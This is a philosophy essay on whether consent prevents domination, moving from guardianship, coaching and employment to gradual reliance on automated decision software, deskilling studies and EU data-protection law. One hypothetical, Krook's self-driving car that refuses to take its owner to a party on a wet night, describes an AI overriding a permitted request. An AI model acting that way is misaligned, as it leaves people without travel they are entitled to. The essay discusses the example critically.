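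It is less clear what control means between two people. Critics have pointed out that one voter among millions hardly controls her government, and Agnes can't vote on every bill Colin pays. She needs the power to stop him. A defender of consent could say that revocable consent is itself a form of control, because she could withdraw it any day and doesn't. This seems right, but it concedes Pettit's main point, because her power to withdraw consent keeps Colin in check. She would be just as safe if she had the power to stop him and had never signed anything.

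In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny argues that republicans have misdescribed the problem, and that people really object to being someone's inferior. On his account, as Pettit explains it, a difference in power makes one person subordinate to another only if the people involved register it. The stronger person may register it by exercising or welcoming the power, or the weaker by submitting to it, for example by feeling grateful that the stronger doesn't use it.

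Pettit replies with the example of Torvald and Nora from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Law and custom give Torvald power over his wife. If subordination were Nora's only problem, Torvald could solve it by being entirely goodwilled and perhaps regretting his power. But Pettit thinks she would still be under his power until the law changed. He also dislikes the moralism of Kolodny's account, which implies that the weaker party is herself to blame if she doesn't stop feeling submissive.

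Although this reply isn't about consent, it implies that if Torvald's goodwill can't remove his power, Nora's willingness can't either. On Kolodny's account, her willingness might even make things worse, because grateful submission is one of the things that turn unequal power into inferiority. Kolodny allows for harmless hierarchies, though. He thinks unequal power is much less objectionable when it is brief, limited or easy to escape, or when the people are equals in some deeper way.

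Pettit's reply also distinguishes domination from the risk of it. Someone who is able to interfere in your life dominates you, but someone who might become able to does not dominate you yet. When Agnes signed, she could still dismiss Colin, so she accepted a risk that he would come to dominate her. Accepting that risk is different from giving him permission to take the power, as it was for the man who walked down the dangerous street.

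### One promise with three ways out

Tessa, a distance runner, agrees to obey her coach, Marek, for four years. He will decide what she eats, when she sleeps, where she lives and which races she enters. She understands the terms, nobody has pressured her, and Marek is kind and wants her to win. Whether he dominates her depends on what happens if she wants to stop.

If she can end the arrangement just by saying so, has kept her own flat, and could join another club tomorrow, the theorists would probably all agree that Marek doesn't dominate her. He can interfere only for as long as she lets him, she doesn't depend on him, he can't make it hard for her to refuse, and society doesn't rank her beneath him. Her consent doesn't produce this result, because he still wouldn't dominate her if she had drifted into obeying him without ever agreeing to, as long as she could leave just by saying so.

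Now suppose that leaving would ruin her. She lives in Marek's house, she would owe him £80,000 in training costs, and no other club will take a runner who has walked out on him. Her exit cost determines how much he can make her do, because she will obey any order that is less bad for her than leaving. Before the debt, let's say, leaving would have cost her the equivalent of £3,000, because the next coach was slightly worse. If she would give £10,000 to be at her brother's wedding, Marek couldn't have made her miss it, since she would have quit first. With the debt, leaving costs at least £83,000, and he can make her miss the wedding and a good deal more. (If the orders come one at a time, and she expects each to be the last, they can cost her more than £83,000 in total.)

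Marilyn Friedman would object that Marek doesn't dominate Tessa unless he arbitrarily interferes with her or tries to. But Victoria Costa has pointed out that, on this view, a woman who avoids trouble by flattering her husband and keeping out of his way is not dominated, because her efforts succeed. If Tessa laughs at Marek's jokes because she can't risk annoying him, his power is already affecting her life.

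So Marek dominates Tessa, although she agreed to the debt and still wants to stay. The domination was consensual at the start and still is. To see what her consent changes, we can compare her with a runner who lost her home and savings in a fire and now depends on Marek just as heavily, without having agreed to it. He has as much power over this runner as over Tessa.

The two runners have different complaints. Tessa can't say that the debt took her by surprise, but she can reproach Marek for asking for a debt that gave him far more power than he needed to coach her. The other runner can't reproach him in this way, because he had nothing to do with the fire. Tessa's consent weakens her reproach but doesn't remove it. An athletics federation that heard runners' appeals and enforced limits on coaches would do more to protect her. Lovett and McCammon could both say that such a federation reduced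 the domination, even if the debt remained.

In the last version, the law enforces the promise, and police officers bring Tessa back to the training camp when she leaves. This is close to a slavery contract with a time limit, and the theories judge it differently. Since she can't leave at all, she is more dependent than ever. Yet if the courts also published clear rules for coaches and enforced them, Lovett would have to say that Marek's power had become less arbitrary than it was when she was living in his house. For Gädeke, this may well be the worst version, because society now officially recognises a class of people whom coaches may command, and Tessa joined it by signing. Pettit would look at the government as well as the coach, because its officers now supply the force, whereas before it had only failed to help her.

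Pettit therefore seems right that whether one person dominates another depends on present control, not past agreement. Agreement still affects which complaints a person has and against whom, and a man who accepts power over someone at her request has usually done less wrong than one who seizes it.

### Love and care

In *Intimacy, Autonomy and (Non) Domination*, Humphries (2018) takes seriously the worry that if being in somebody's power is enough for domination, perhaps nobody who values freedom should fall in love. Alice directs her own life until she meets Bryony. She then has the chance of a job she has wanted for years, but taking it would end the relationship. Bryony has done nothing wrong, yet without her Alice wouldn't face this choice. If that means Bryony dominates Alice, then Alice probably dominates Bryony too, because each can hurt the other just as badly.

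Some philosophers accept that two people can dominate each other. Andreas Schmidt imagines a Wild West without law, where whoever shoots first almost certainly kills the other person and never faces punishment. MacRae explains in *Does domination require unequal power?* that everyone there has unconstrained power over everyone else, but nobody has more power than anybody else. The example persuaded Lovett to drop his requirement that domination be unequal. MacRae thinks the gunslingers depend on each other's arbitrary will but don't dominate each other, because inequality is what is wrong with slavery and tyranny. Whether or not we call this domination, the gunslingers would be unsafe despite their equal power, even if they had agreed to live that way.

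Humphries answers the worry about love by distinguishing being easily hurt from being vulnerable to domination. A person is vulnerable to domination when her relationships and institutions leave her open to unjust interference without effective recourse. A musician who turns professional takes on new duties and will be miserable if she fails, but nobody has interfered with her. Love brings duties too, such as comforting an unhappy partner, and these may be part of the life a person wants. Humphries thinks partners consent to many of these duties as they go along. One explains that something is vital to her, and the other accepts or refuses the duty. If refusing would mean a beating or public humiliation, this consent is very dubious.

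His answer suggests that we can't measure domination only by how much someone would lose by leaving. Leaving Bryony might hurt Alice more than losing £83,000 would, but it would hurt because she'd be losing Bryony, and losing someone you love always hurts. Tessa would lose her home and her solvency, which Marek has made depend on her staying even though they have nothing to do with running. A wife who can't leave because her husband controls the bank account is in Tessa's position even if she also loves him.

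Humphries is less convincing when he says that someone who behaves badly can't do it again unless his partner lets him. One blow can cause permanent damage, and one transfer can empty a joint account, so recourse has to deter the first offence as well as prevent the second. He also thinks that a woman in Britain almost always has less recourse against a violent man than a man would have against her, so her male partner has a dominating position even if he is devoted to her and would never use it. If that is right, the couple can't remove his dominating position by agreement, because it depends on how other people would respond if she asked for help.

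Some partners agree that one will obey the other within set limits, and they choose a word that stops everything at once. If the word works, the partner who obeys has the final say, so the arrangement only resembles domination. Humphries remarks that people who enjoy such arrangements don't want society at large to think them worthless. The arrangement may still become domination if the partner in charge ignores the word, or if one of them can't afford to move out.

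Care raises a different problem, because a person who needs it often can't leave, object or consent. Critics such as Friedman think the republican theory makes carers unreasonably suspect. A nurse who would never consider it could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. Pettit accepts that even loving parents would dominate their children if there were no law. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a possible reply, that domination depends on what people can do without risking punishment, not on what is physically possible. A nurse who would go to prison for infecting a wound can't do it at will. The theory therefore implies that somebody should inspect the nursing home, not that we should distrust nurses. An inspector would help Agnes at eighty more than the document she signed at sixty-eight.

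### Ordinary work

Almost everyone who has a job agreed to take it, and most employees must follow someone else's orders at work. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a law limiting bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. Justice Harlan dissented, noting that employers and workers were not on an equal footing and that need often compelled workers to accept conditions that overtaxed their strength. Anderson (2015), in *Equality and Freedom in the Workplace*, thinks that defenders of free markets and their liberal critics share a blind spot because both treat the issue as one of negotiating the terms of the labour contract.

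An employment contract may specify the wage and hours but very little about what the boss can order during those hours. Even if the bargaining was fair, we still don't know what an employee can do about a bad order in her third year.

Humphries compares two workers. Cat has a strong union behind her. Her boss can still threaten her with dismissal or give her too much work, but she can call on the union for help, and if that fails she can leave without ending up homeless. Dee works for a man who breaks unions. If she fights him she faces his strikebreakers, and if she leaves she may starve. Dee's employer dominates her and Cat's doesn't, even if both women signed the same contract equally willingly. Decent unemployment benefit would make Dee less vulnerable without any change to her contract.

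Humphries says that starvation isn't part of what it means to lose a job, whereas heartbreak is part of what it means to lose someone you love. That is true, but losing your wages is part of losing a job, and someone without savings or benefits may be unable to afford food by the end of the month.

Some nineteenth-century American labour reformers thought that changing employers wasn't enough. An 1886 article in the *Journal of United Labor*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, complained that a few people owned all the land and tools, so "the worker cannot produce without giving himself a boss, or master". Alex Gourevitch calls this structural domination. A worker in this position hasn't freely chosen to have a boss, even if he freely chooses which one. Pettit agrees that need can drive people into contracts under which others will probably dominate them. He wants the state to provide enough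 welfare that nobody can take advantage of people's need in this way.

The theory condemns jobs that people can neither safely leave nor effectively complain about, and a great many willing employees have such jobs. It does not condemn ordinary employment. A plumber who works for a large firm but could find another job within a week has little to fear from the firm, and an office worker who can appeal against unfair orders may have little to fear either.

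### Who dominates through a machine

Some warehouse and delivery workers have no human boss to complain to. Software assigns their work and may cut their paid hours or dismiss them if they fall short of its standards. Yanis Varoufakis calls such programs "algo-bosses", and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the workers typically have no way to contest the software's decisions. The software now does much of what a manager used to do, but it isn't obvious that the software is the workers' master.

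Pettit and Lovett hold that only agents can dominate, because being dominated means having a master. If the software isn't an agent, the company dominates the workers through it, since the directors could lower the targets tomorrow. The workers may have agreed to the software when they took the job, but that gives them no say over the targets.

Other theorists think that looking only for a master overlooks part of domination. William Clare Roberts finds in Marx the idea that market forces can dominate people. A factory owner may want to lower the targets but fear that his competitors would then drive him out of business. Republican theorists usually answer that markets, laws and customs give people power over one another but don't themselves dominate anyone. Rafeeq Hasan objects that this makes a tyrant essentially no different from a bandit with a gun, although the tyrant has law and custom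 behind him.

Suppose Colin installs a program that pays Agnes's bills and blocks all her other spending, and then retires abroad. If he can still change the settings, he still dominates her. If he dies and nobody else can change them, her spending is just as restricted, but it no longer depends on anyone's will. A strict republican would have to say that her domination ended when Colin died. This sounds odd, but her situation has changed, because she no longer has reason to flatter anyone. On Pettit's own principles, she may still have a complaint against a government that could order the bank to ignore the program but doesn't. And if the bank can override the program whenever it chooses, the bank may now dominate her.

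Sometimes the people in control are hard to identify because there are so many of them. In Pettit's example, hostile racists in a café dominate a customer who walks in if each of them knows that the others would back him up in telling the customer to leave, even though they have never made a plan. Bank clerks, letting agents and receptionists who all turn Agnes away because a program has flagged her could form a similar group, provided each knows that the others will do the same. They don't need to have written the program or even understand it.

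Jonne Maas applies the republican idea to these systems in *Machine Learning and Power Relations* (2022). She argues that the people a system affects depend on those who develop and use it, and that without effective accountability this dependence amounts to domination. Her argument is strongest for systems on which basic liberties depend. Someone who dislikes the films a program recommends can ignore them, but a defendant can't ignore the risk score a judge uses to decide whether to grant bail. Maas proposes external audits and better ways to contest how a system works.

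In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2022), Claire Benn and Seth Lazar doubt that we should concentrate on how a system treats a particular person. They think the usual objections to automated influence, such as manipulation and exploitation, have more force against the whole structure, and that the underlying problem is whether such power is legitimate. The two approaches are compatible, since a defendant scored by a company's software can want someone to answer for his score and also ask who gave the company a part in deciding who waits for trial in prison.

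Whether software could dominate people in its own right depends on what an agent is. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. He applies this definition to individuals and to groups, including a local council, which can make new plans, and a team of life-savers, who only carry out existing ones. The definition doesn't require an agent to be alive, so some software might meet it.

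Pettit also holds that a dominating agent must know it has the means to interfere, because without that knowledge it can't use them. It is unclear what would count as knowledge in a program, though a program can at least represent the fact that lowering a worker's score will get her fewer shifts. If a program met both conditions and its owners couldn't restrain it, Pettit's theory would seem to imply that it dominated her. If its owners could restrain it but had no obligation to do so, both they and the program would dominate her.

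Pettit once considered a state run by a robot with no will of its own, designed to do whatever the citizens might wish. He dismissed it partly because he thought no robot could keep the law up to date as technology and people's interests changed. A better machine might overcome that objection. But he also pointed out that people would still have to decide how to put the robot in charge and how to raise questions about it afterwards, and a better machine would not remove that difficulty. Even if Agnes chose such a program herself and approved of everything it did, she would still need some way to stop it.

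## Voluntary reliance on automated decision systems

Agnes handed her affairs to Colin in a single document, but people who come to rely on software usually start with something much smaller. Agnes's niece Hannah, who runs a bakery, begins by letting a program pay her flour bills. Twelve years later it orders her stock, sets her prices, chooses her insurance and drafts her letters to the landlord, and she couldn't keep the shop open for a week without it. She would have refused this dependence if someone had offered it to her at the start, but nobody did, and she can't name a day on which she accepted it.

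Much of the program's output is only advice, but Hannah nearly always follows it, so the program counts as an automated decision system.

### From one task to dependence

Hannah's first agreement is narrow and clear. She lets the company that runs the program pay any invoice that matches an order, and she can cancel whenever she likes. She hasn't agreed to let it choose her suppliers. If the company starts choosing them without asking her, it is in the same position as the researcher who wanted to use diabetics' blood to study mood disorders.

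Often, though, users themselves expand what they delegate. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes people who asked the chatbot Claude what to write to someone they were courting, sent its words with little or no change, and returned for the next message. They chose to request each message, but someone who does this a hundred times may never have considered whether she wants a chatbot to write these messages for her as a regular practice.

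For the first few months, Hannah compares every payment with the invoice. She finds one mistake, worth £12, reasonably decides that checking isn't worth her evenings, and stops. Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025), in *Safeguarding Autonomy*, call this passive over-reliance, in which people trust a system too much or are tired of supervising it. They cite an experiment in which people trusted robots too much during an emergency evacuation. They also warn that users may assume the options a system presents are the only ones. Hannah could still catch a wrong payment if she looked, but studying the three insurers on her screen won't tell her about a fourth that the program left out.

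*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) reports a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI said they thought less critically when they used it. But these were self-reports, and the workers may have trusted the AI most with tasks that needed little thought.

When Hannah stops checking the program, she doesn't give anyone a new permission. If it starts overpaying a supplier, the company can call her careless, but it can't say she agreed to the overpayments.

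After some years, Hannah has forgotten how to do her own accounts. This loss results from what she permitted, like nerve damage after surgery. If the company warned her that it might happen, she has little to complain about. If it knew and kept quiet, it behaved like the osteopath who didn't tell Diego that cracking his neck was dangerous. Meanwhile, the bookkeeper she used to pay has retired, and no one has replaced him because the other shops use the program too. Hannah's agreement with the company didn't cover that change, which resulted from her neighbours' choices and, to a small extent, her own.

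Finally, stopping would now cost more than she could bear. In the first year, leaving would have taken a weekend and perhaps £200. Now she would have to close for a month, hire someone from another town and re-enter ten years of records, which would cost £9,000. Like Tessa with her coach, she will put up with anything that is less bad for her than leaving, such as an £8,000 price rise. She certainly didn't agree to be in this position when she started.

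A provider can also withdraw what people have come to rely on. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes how the makers of Replika, a companion chatbot, ended its erotic conversations in 2023. Users were so upset that the company posted information about suicide prevention, and it later restored the feature for people whose "relationships" had begun before the change. The article, which is mainly about physical robots, suggests that knowing how such a system works may not stop people becoming attached to it, since people also become attached to film characters they know aren't real. If that is right, telling Hannah everything on the first day would make her consent better informed but wouldn't make the later steps much less likely.

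Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that when chatbots act like friends or carers, harm seldom lies in a single reply and usually comes from the course of the relationship, as decisions gradually "migrate to the system". The article proposes a framework and doesn't test it, but it identifies a problem for consent, because users normally give or refuse permission for one thing at a time.

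### Adding up small risks

Suppose that each year of relying on the program carries a 1% chance that Hannah permanently loses the ability to manage without it. Nobody has measured such a figure, so the 1% is only an example. If the risk in each year is independent of the others, she has a 0.99 chance of getting through one year safely and a 0.99 × 0.99 chance of getting through two. For a yearly risk p, the chance that the loss happens at some point in n years is

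1 − (1 − p)^n.

A 1% yearly risk of losing the ability adds up to 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%, over forty years. Adding 1% forty times gives 40%, which is too high because someone who has already lost the ability can't lose it again. To keep the forty-year risk below 10%, the yearly risk would have to be below about 0.26%, or one in 380.

Hannah can easily go wrong by considering one year at a time. Suppose a year with the program is worth 10 more to her than a year without it, and a year of being stuck is 50 worse. If she looks only at the coming year, she expects to gain

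0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4,

so renewing looks like a good deal every January. But if she gets stuck, she will be stuck for all the years she has left. With forty years ahead of her, the expected value of using the program for just one year is

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 × 40 = 9.9 − 20 = −10.1.

Agnes's niece should refuse. Agnes, at sixty-eight, might reasonably use the program, because with nineteen years ahead of her the result would be 9.9 − 9.5, which is slightly above zero.

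Hannah never chooses whether to accept a one in three chance of being stuck, although that is her risk over forty renewals. Each year she decides only whether to run a risk of 1%, and by the twentieth year the earlier risks are behind her. One could argue that she has still agreed to the larger risk, since she can do the sum as well as anybody. But the 33% applies to a plan to renew forty times, and she never made such a plan. Even if she had, she would have accepted only the risk of being stuck, not being stuck itself.

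The company can see the total more easily, because it has thousands of customers at every stage. If it knows that a third of them end up unable to leave but tells new customers only about the 1%, on Dougherty's principle it can't defend itself by pointing out that customers kept renewing.

The formula depends on assumptions that may well be false. The yearly risk probably isn't constant, because each year in which Hannah doesn't practise makes the next more dangerous. If the risk starts at half a per cent and doubles every ten years, her total risk over forty years is 53%. Hannah may also be uncertain what the risk is. Suppose it is equally likely to be zero or 2% a year. She still has a 1% chance of loss in the first year, but her total risk over forty years is only about 28%, and each safe year is some evidence that her yearly risk is zero.

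Losses can also be reversible. If each year 1% of those who can manage alone lose the ability, and a quarter of those who have lost it regain it, the share without it eventually settles at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.25), or just under 4%. The long-run share therefore depends heavily on whether people recover their skills when they stop using the software.

The formula also doesn't account for whether many people suffer the loss at once. If the company goes bankrupt, every baker in the county may need a bookkeeper on the same morning. And real losses can rarely be dated to a particular year. Hannah's knowledge of her accounts faded slowly. For the first few years she could have regained it with a week's study, but later she would have needed a month.

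### Doctors without their software

The best evidence about lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks at the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible growths on the screen during the exam. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

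Researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected at most a small effect, and that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates.

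This is a large drop in three months, but the study doesn't establish what caused it. The researchers didn't assign patients to the two periods at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), also noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software came in. A doctor who examines many more patients may look less carefully at each, with or without AI. The researchers concluded only that continuous exposure "might reduce" unassisted detection, as HMP Global Learning Network reports.

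A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without the AI software, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's final results differed significantly from its first. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and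 two stayed about the same.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software with other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. If it is, the danger to such skills is much smaller than the model of irreversible loss implies.

But the experienced Norwegians didn't find more polyps with the software than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose much skill. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14), and the patients in that phase were older and had different complaints. The trial also couldn't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the estimated odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval from 0.76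 to 1.12. The Polish estimate for adenomas, 0.69, is outside that interval, but a drop of a fifth in the odds would be within it.

Neither study provides much direct evidence about autonomy. A doctor who misses more adenomas still makes her own decisions about her life, and her hospital could send her for retraining. No one followed these doctors for ten years or measured what they would lose by giving up the software permanently. The studies are relevant to Hannah's third step, but they cover only one kind of skill.

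### A million and a half conversations

The largest study with evidence about personal decisions is by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers used Claude models to classify the conversations so that no one had to read them.

The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, they looked for conversations in which Claude confirmed delusions, or a user asked it to judge whether she was a good person or to make her decisions for her.

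Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1% in those about software development, which made up about 40% of the total. Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In about one in 2,100, a user appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and in about one in 5,600, to have acted against their own values. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The rates of actual harm are probably too low, since people who regret a message may not return to tell the chatbot.

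A few users had come to rely on Claude much more than Hannah had. They consulted it before doing almost anything, even to decide whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average when there were signs that a user had actually come to believe something false. They were well below average when there were signs that a user had acted or judged against her own values, but this is partly because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret.

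A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a conversation, and perhaps that she wanted to defer to someone, which the researchers accept as a possible explanation. It isn't consent, because it doesn't show that she would accept depending on Claude a year later. The ratings suggest that people may be slow to leave a bad arrangement if it is pleasant.

The study can't show that reliance leads to a loss of autonomy over time, because it analyzed single conversations rather than following users. Disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations during the year, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, users had changed, or different people had started leaving ratings. The results also come from only one company's chatbot. The classifier's ratings were within one level of human judges' ratings in over 95% of cases, but the scale had only four levels, so the classifier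 could often have rated moderate cases as severe and still reached that figure.

### Happy slaves

Krook thinks people could become "happy slaves" to AI even if it always acted in their interests. He imagines a system much more intelligent than we are, which chooses our dinners, jobs and partners better than we could. We would have to either follow it or insist on our freedom and live worse lives. As people kept choosing to follow it, they would lose the skill of deciding, and institutions would stop taking human decisions seriously. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court gives one person control of another's affairs. Britney Spears lived under one for thirteen years, while touring and performing, before she told a judge that she wanted her life back.

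The name comes from slave owners in the American South, who claimed that their slaves were happy. Krook quotes Frederick Douglass, a former slave who wrote that slaves sang most when they were unhappiest. Krook concludes that people without freedom can't be truly happy and that nothing could compensate them for losing it.

The comparison is unfair in one important respect, since the slaves had never agreed to anything. Krook's argument is also inconsistent. If nothing can compensate for the loss of autonomy, a life in which the AI makes every decision is worse than a life of one's own mistakes, so it can't be illogical to refuse it. But he says refusing would become illogical because it would lead to worse outcomes. He could avoid the inconsistency by saying that each decision looks better when the AI makes it, although the whole life is worse. This seems to be the most convincing version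 of his argument, and it describes the mistake Hannah made when she considered one January at a time.

The opposing view is that delegation gives people more control over their lives. Krook himself cites insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, and a fatal crash ends a person's autonomy. Sharma and colleagues deny that losing a skill is always disempowering. People who use satellite navigation may lose the ability to steer by the stars, but they can still go where they want. Hannah hates bookkeeping, and the program gives her time to make better bread. It would be cruel to tell a man who finds writing very difficult that he is becoming a slave, when a chatbot's help may let him answer his own letters for the first time.

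This reply is right about most of what people now delegate, but it depends on what counts as being empowered. Sharma and colleagues deliberately define disempowerment by what happens to a person, not by what she can do. On their definition, someone could be fully empowered by a program that always acted on her values, even if she couldn't stop it. She would be in the same position as the subjects of Enoch's agreeable dictatorship. The definition suits a study of transcripts, but it can't settle the dispute with Krook, who worries about people losing the final say.

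Krook imagines a self-driving car with strict instructions to keep everyone safe. On a wet Sunday night, it refuses to take you to your best friend's birthday party. A car that drove you there would have extended your autonomy, since you would have decided to go and left the steering to something better at it. This car instead decides for you whether the party is worth the risk. The refusal is only annoying if you can call a taxi, but if there are no taxis because everyone owns such a car, you can't go.

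### People who never agreed

Hannah can waive only her own rights, but her choices may still affect what other people can do.

Suppose ten drivers cost their insurer £100, £200 and so on up to £1,000 a year in claims, and each knows her own figure. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges everyone the average, £550. It then offers to let software set the price for anyone who puts a tracking device in her car. The software is accurate, so the five cheapest drivers accept because they will now pay between £100 and £500. The other five cost £800 on average, so the insurer raises the standard price to £800, and the £600 and £700 drivers accept as well. This raises the standard price to £900, so the £800 driver accepts, which raises it to £950, so the £900 driver accepts. Only the most expensive driver is left, and she gains nothing by refusing, because the insurer can work out what she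 costs.

The £900 driver would have preferred to keep paying £550 without a tracker. Nobody deceived or threatened her when she finally agreed to one, and her consent may be valid. But eight other people, who had no authority to decide for her, had removed the option she preferred through their own decisions.

It doesn't follow that they wronged her. She had no right to have careful drivers pay for her accidents. People who bought cars a century ago put livery stables out of business without asking everyone who still rode a horse, and they didn't need to. If every choice that shrank someone else's options required that person's consent, people could do very little.

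But some alternatives matter more than cheap insurance. If most people in Hannah's town bank through an app, the bank may close its last counter, and an old man who can't use the app will be unable to manage his own money. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues call it forced over-reliance when people have to use a system to avoid being shut out of society. The old man may eventually sign up with his grandson's help, but his signature doesn't show that he prefers the app, and the bank can't treat the earlier customers' consent as his. If the bank says that all its customers chose the app, it matters how many did so while the counter was still open. His complaint is probably against the bank, or against a government that lets banks close every counter, rather than against his neighbours.

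A user's loss of skill can also harm other people. If the Polish doctors really did become worse at finding adenomas unaided, the harm fell on the patients whose growths they missed. Those patients had agreed to a colonoscopy, but probably few of them had agreed to a doctor whose skill had declined through using AI to examine other people. Effects like these could become common, since at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

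### Taking consent back under European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people withdraw their consent, so it is a good test of how far a legal right can protect them. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

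Under Article 7(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can withdraw her consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make the organisation's earlier use of her data unlawful. Under the regulation's preamble, consent isn't free if someone can't refuse or withdraw it without detriment.

A German bank refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, companies could avoid the limits on automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR by having one firm calculate the score and another formally make the decision. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition,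 so people don't have to object before it protects them.

In February 2025, the court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Saying how far different data would have changed the result might help, but handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

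These judgments make it much easier to contest a decision. They help less with revocability, because neither depended on consent. The two customers had asked for a loan and a phone, and firms they hadn't chosen had scored them, so they had no consent to withdraw.

Suppose, though, that a lender relies on Hannah's explicit consent when its software decides on her overdraft. If she withdraws it, the lender must stop making automated decisions about her on that basis, and it will need somebody who can judge whether a bakery is a good risk. If its staff have spent ten years approving whatever the software recommended, they may no longer be able to judge that themselves. The colonoscopy studies don't establish how serious this problem is, but a right to human intervention depends on having people who are competent to intervene.

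Article 22 mostly doesn't cover Hannah's dependence on her own bakery program, because it deals with decisions that organisations make about people and probably doesn't apply when someone asks for advice and takes it. The company that runs the program will usually process her data under their contract, so Article 7(3) may not apply either. Article 20 might be more useful to her, since it lets people move the personal data they have provided to a competitor. That could make leaving easier, but she would still be without her bookkeeper and unable to do her own accounts.

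The role of consent may also shrink. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree before the change becomes law. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, but companies would have less reason to ask for consent, and people who weren't asked couldn't later withdraw it. Britain has already replaced Article 22 in its own law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can make most significant decisions by software alone without consent, provided they tell people and let them contest the result. Stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health records.

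So a legal right to withdraw consent can stop a company from processing someone's data, but it can't make that person able to live without the service. Hannah has some control over whether she can do without the program. If she turned it off every January and ran the bakery herself, as the Norwegian doctors worked without their software in the final phase of the trial, she would keep some of her skill and find out how hard leaving would be while she still could leave. The old man at the bank can't do anything similar unless someone keeps a counter open.
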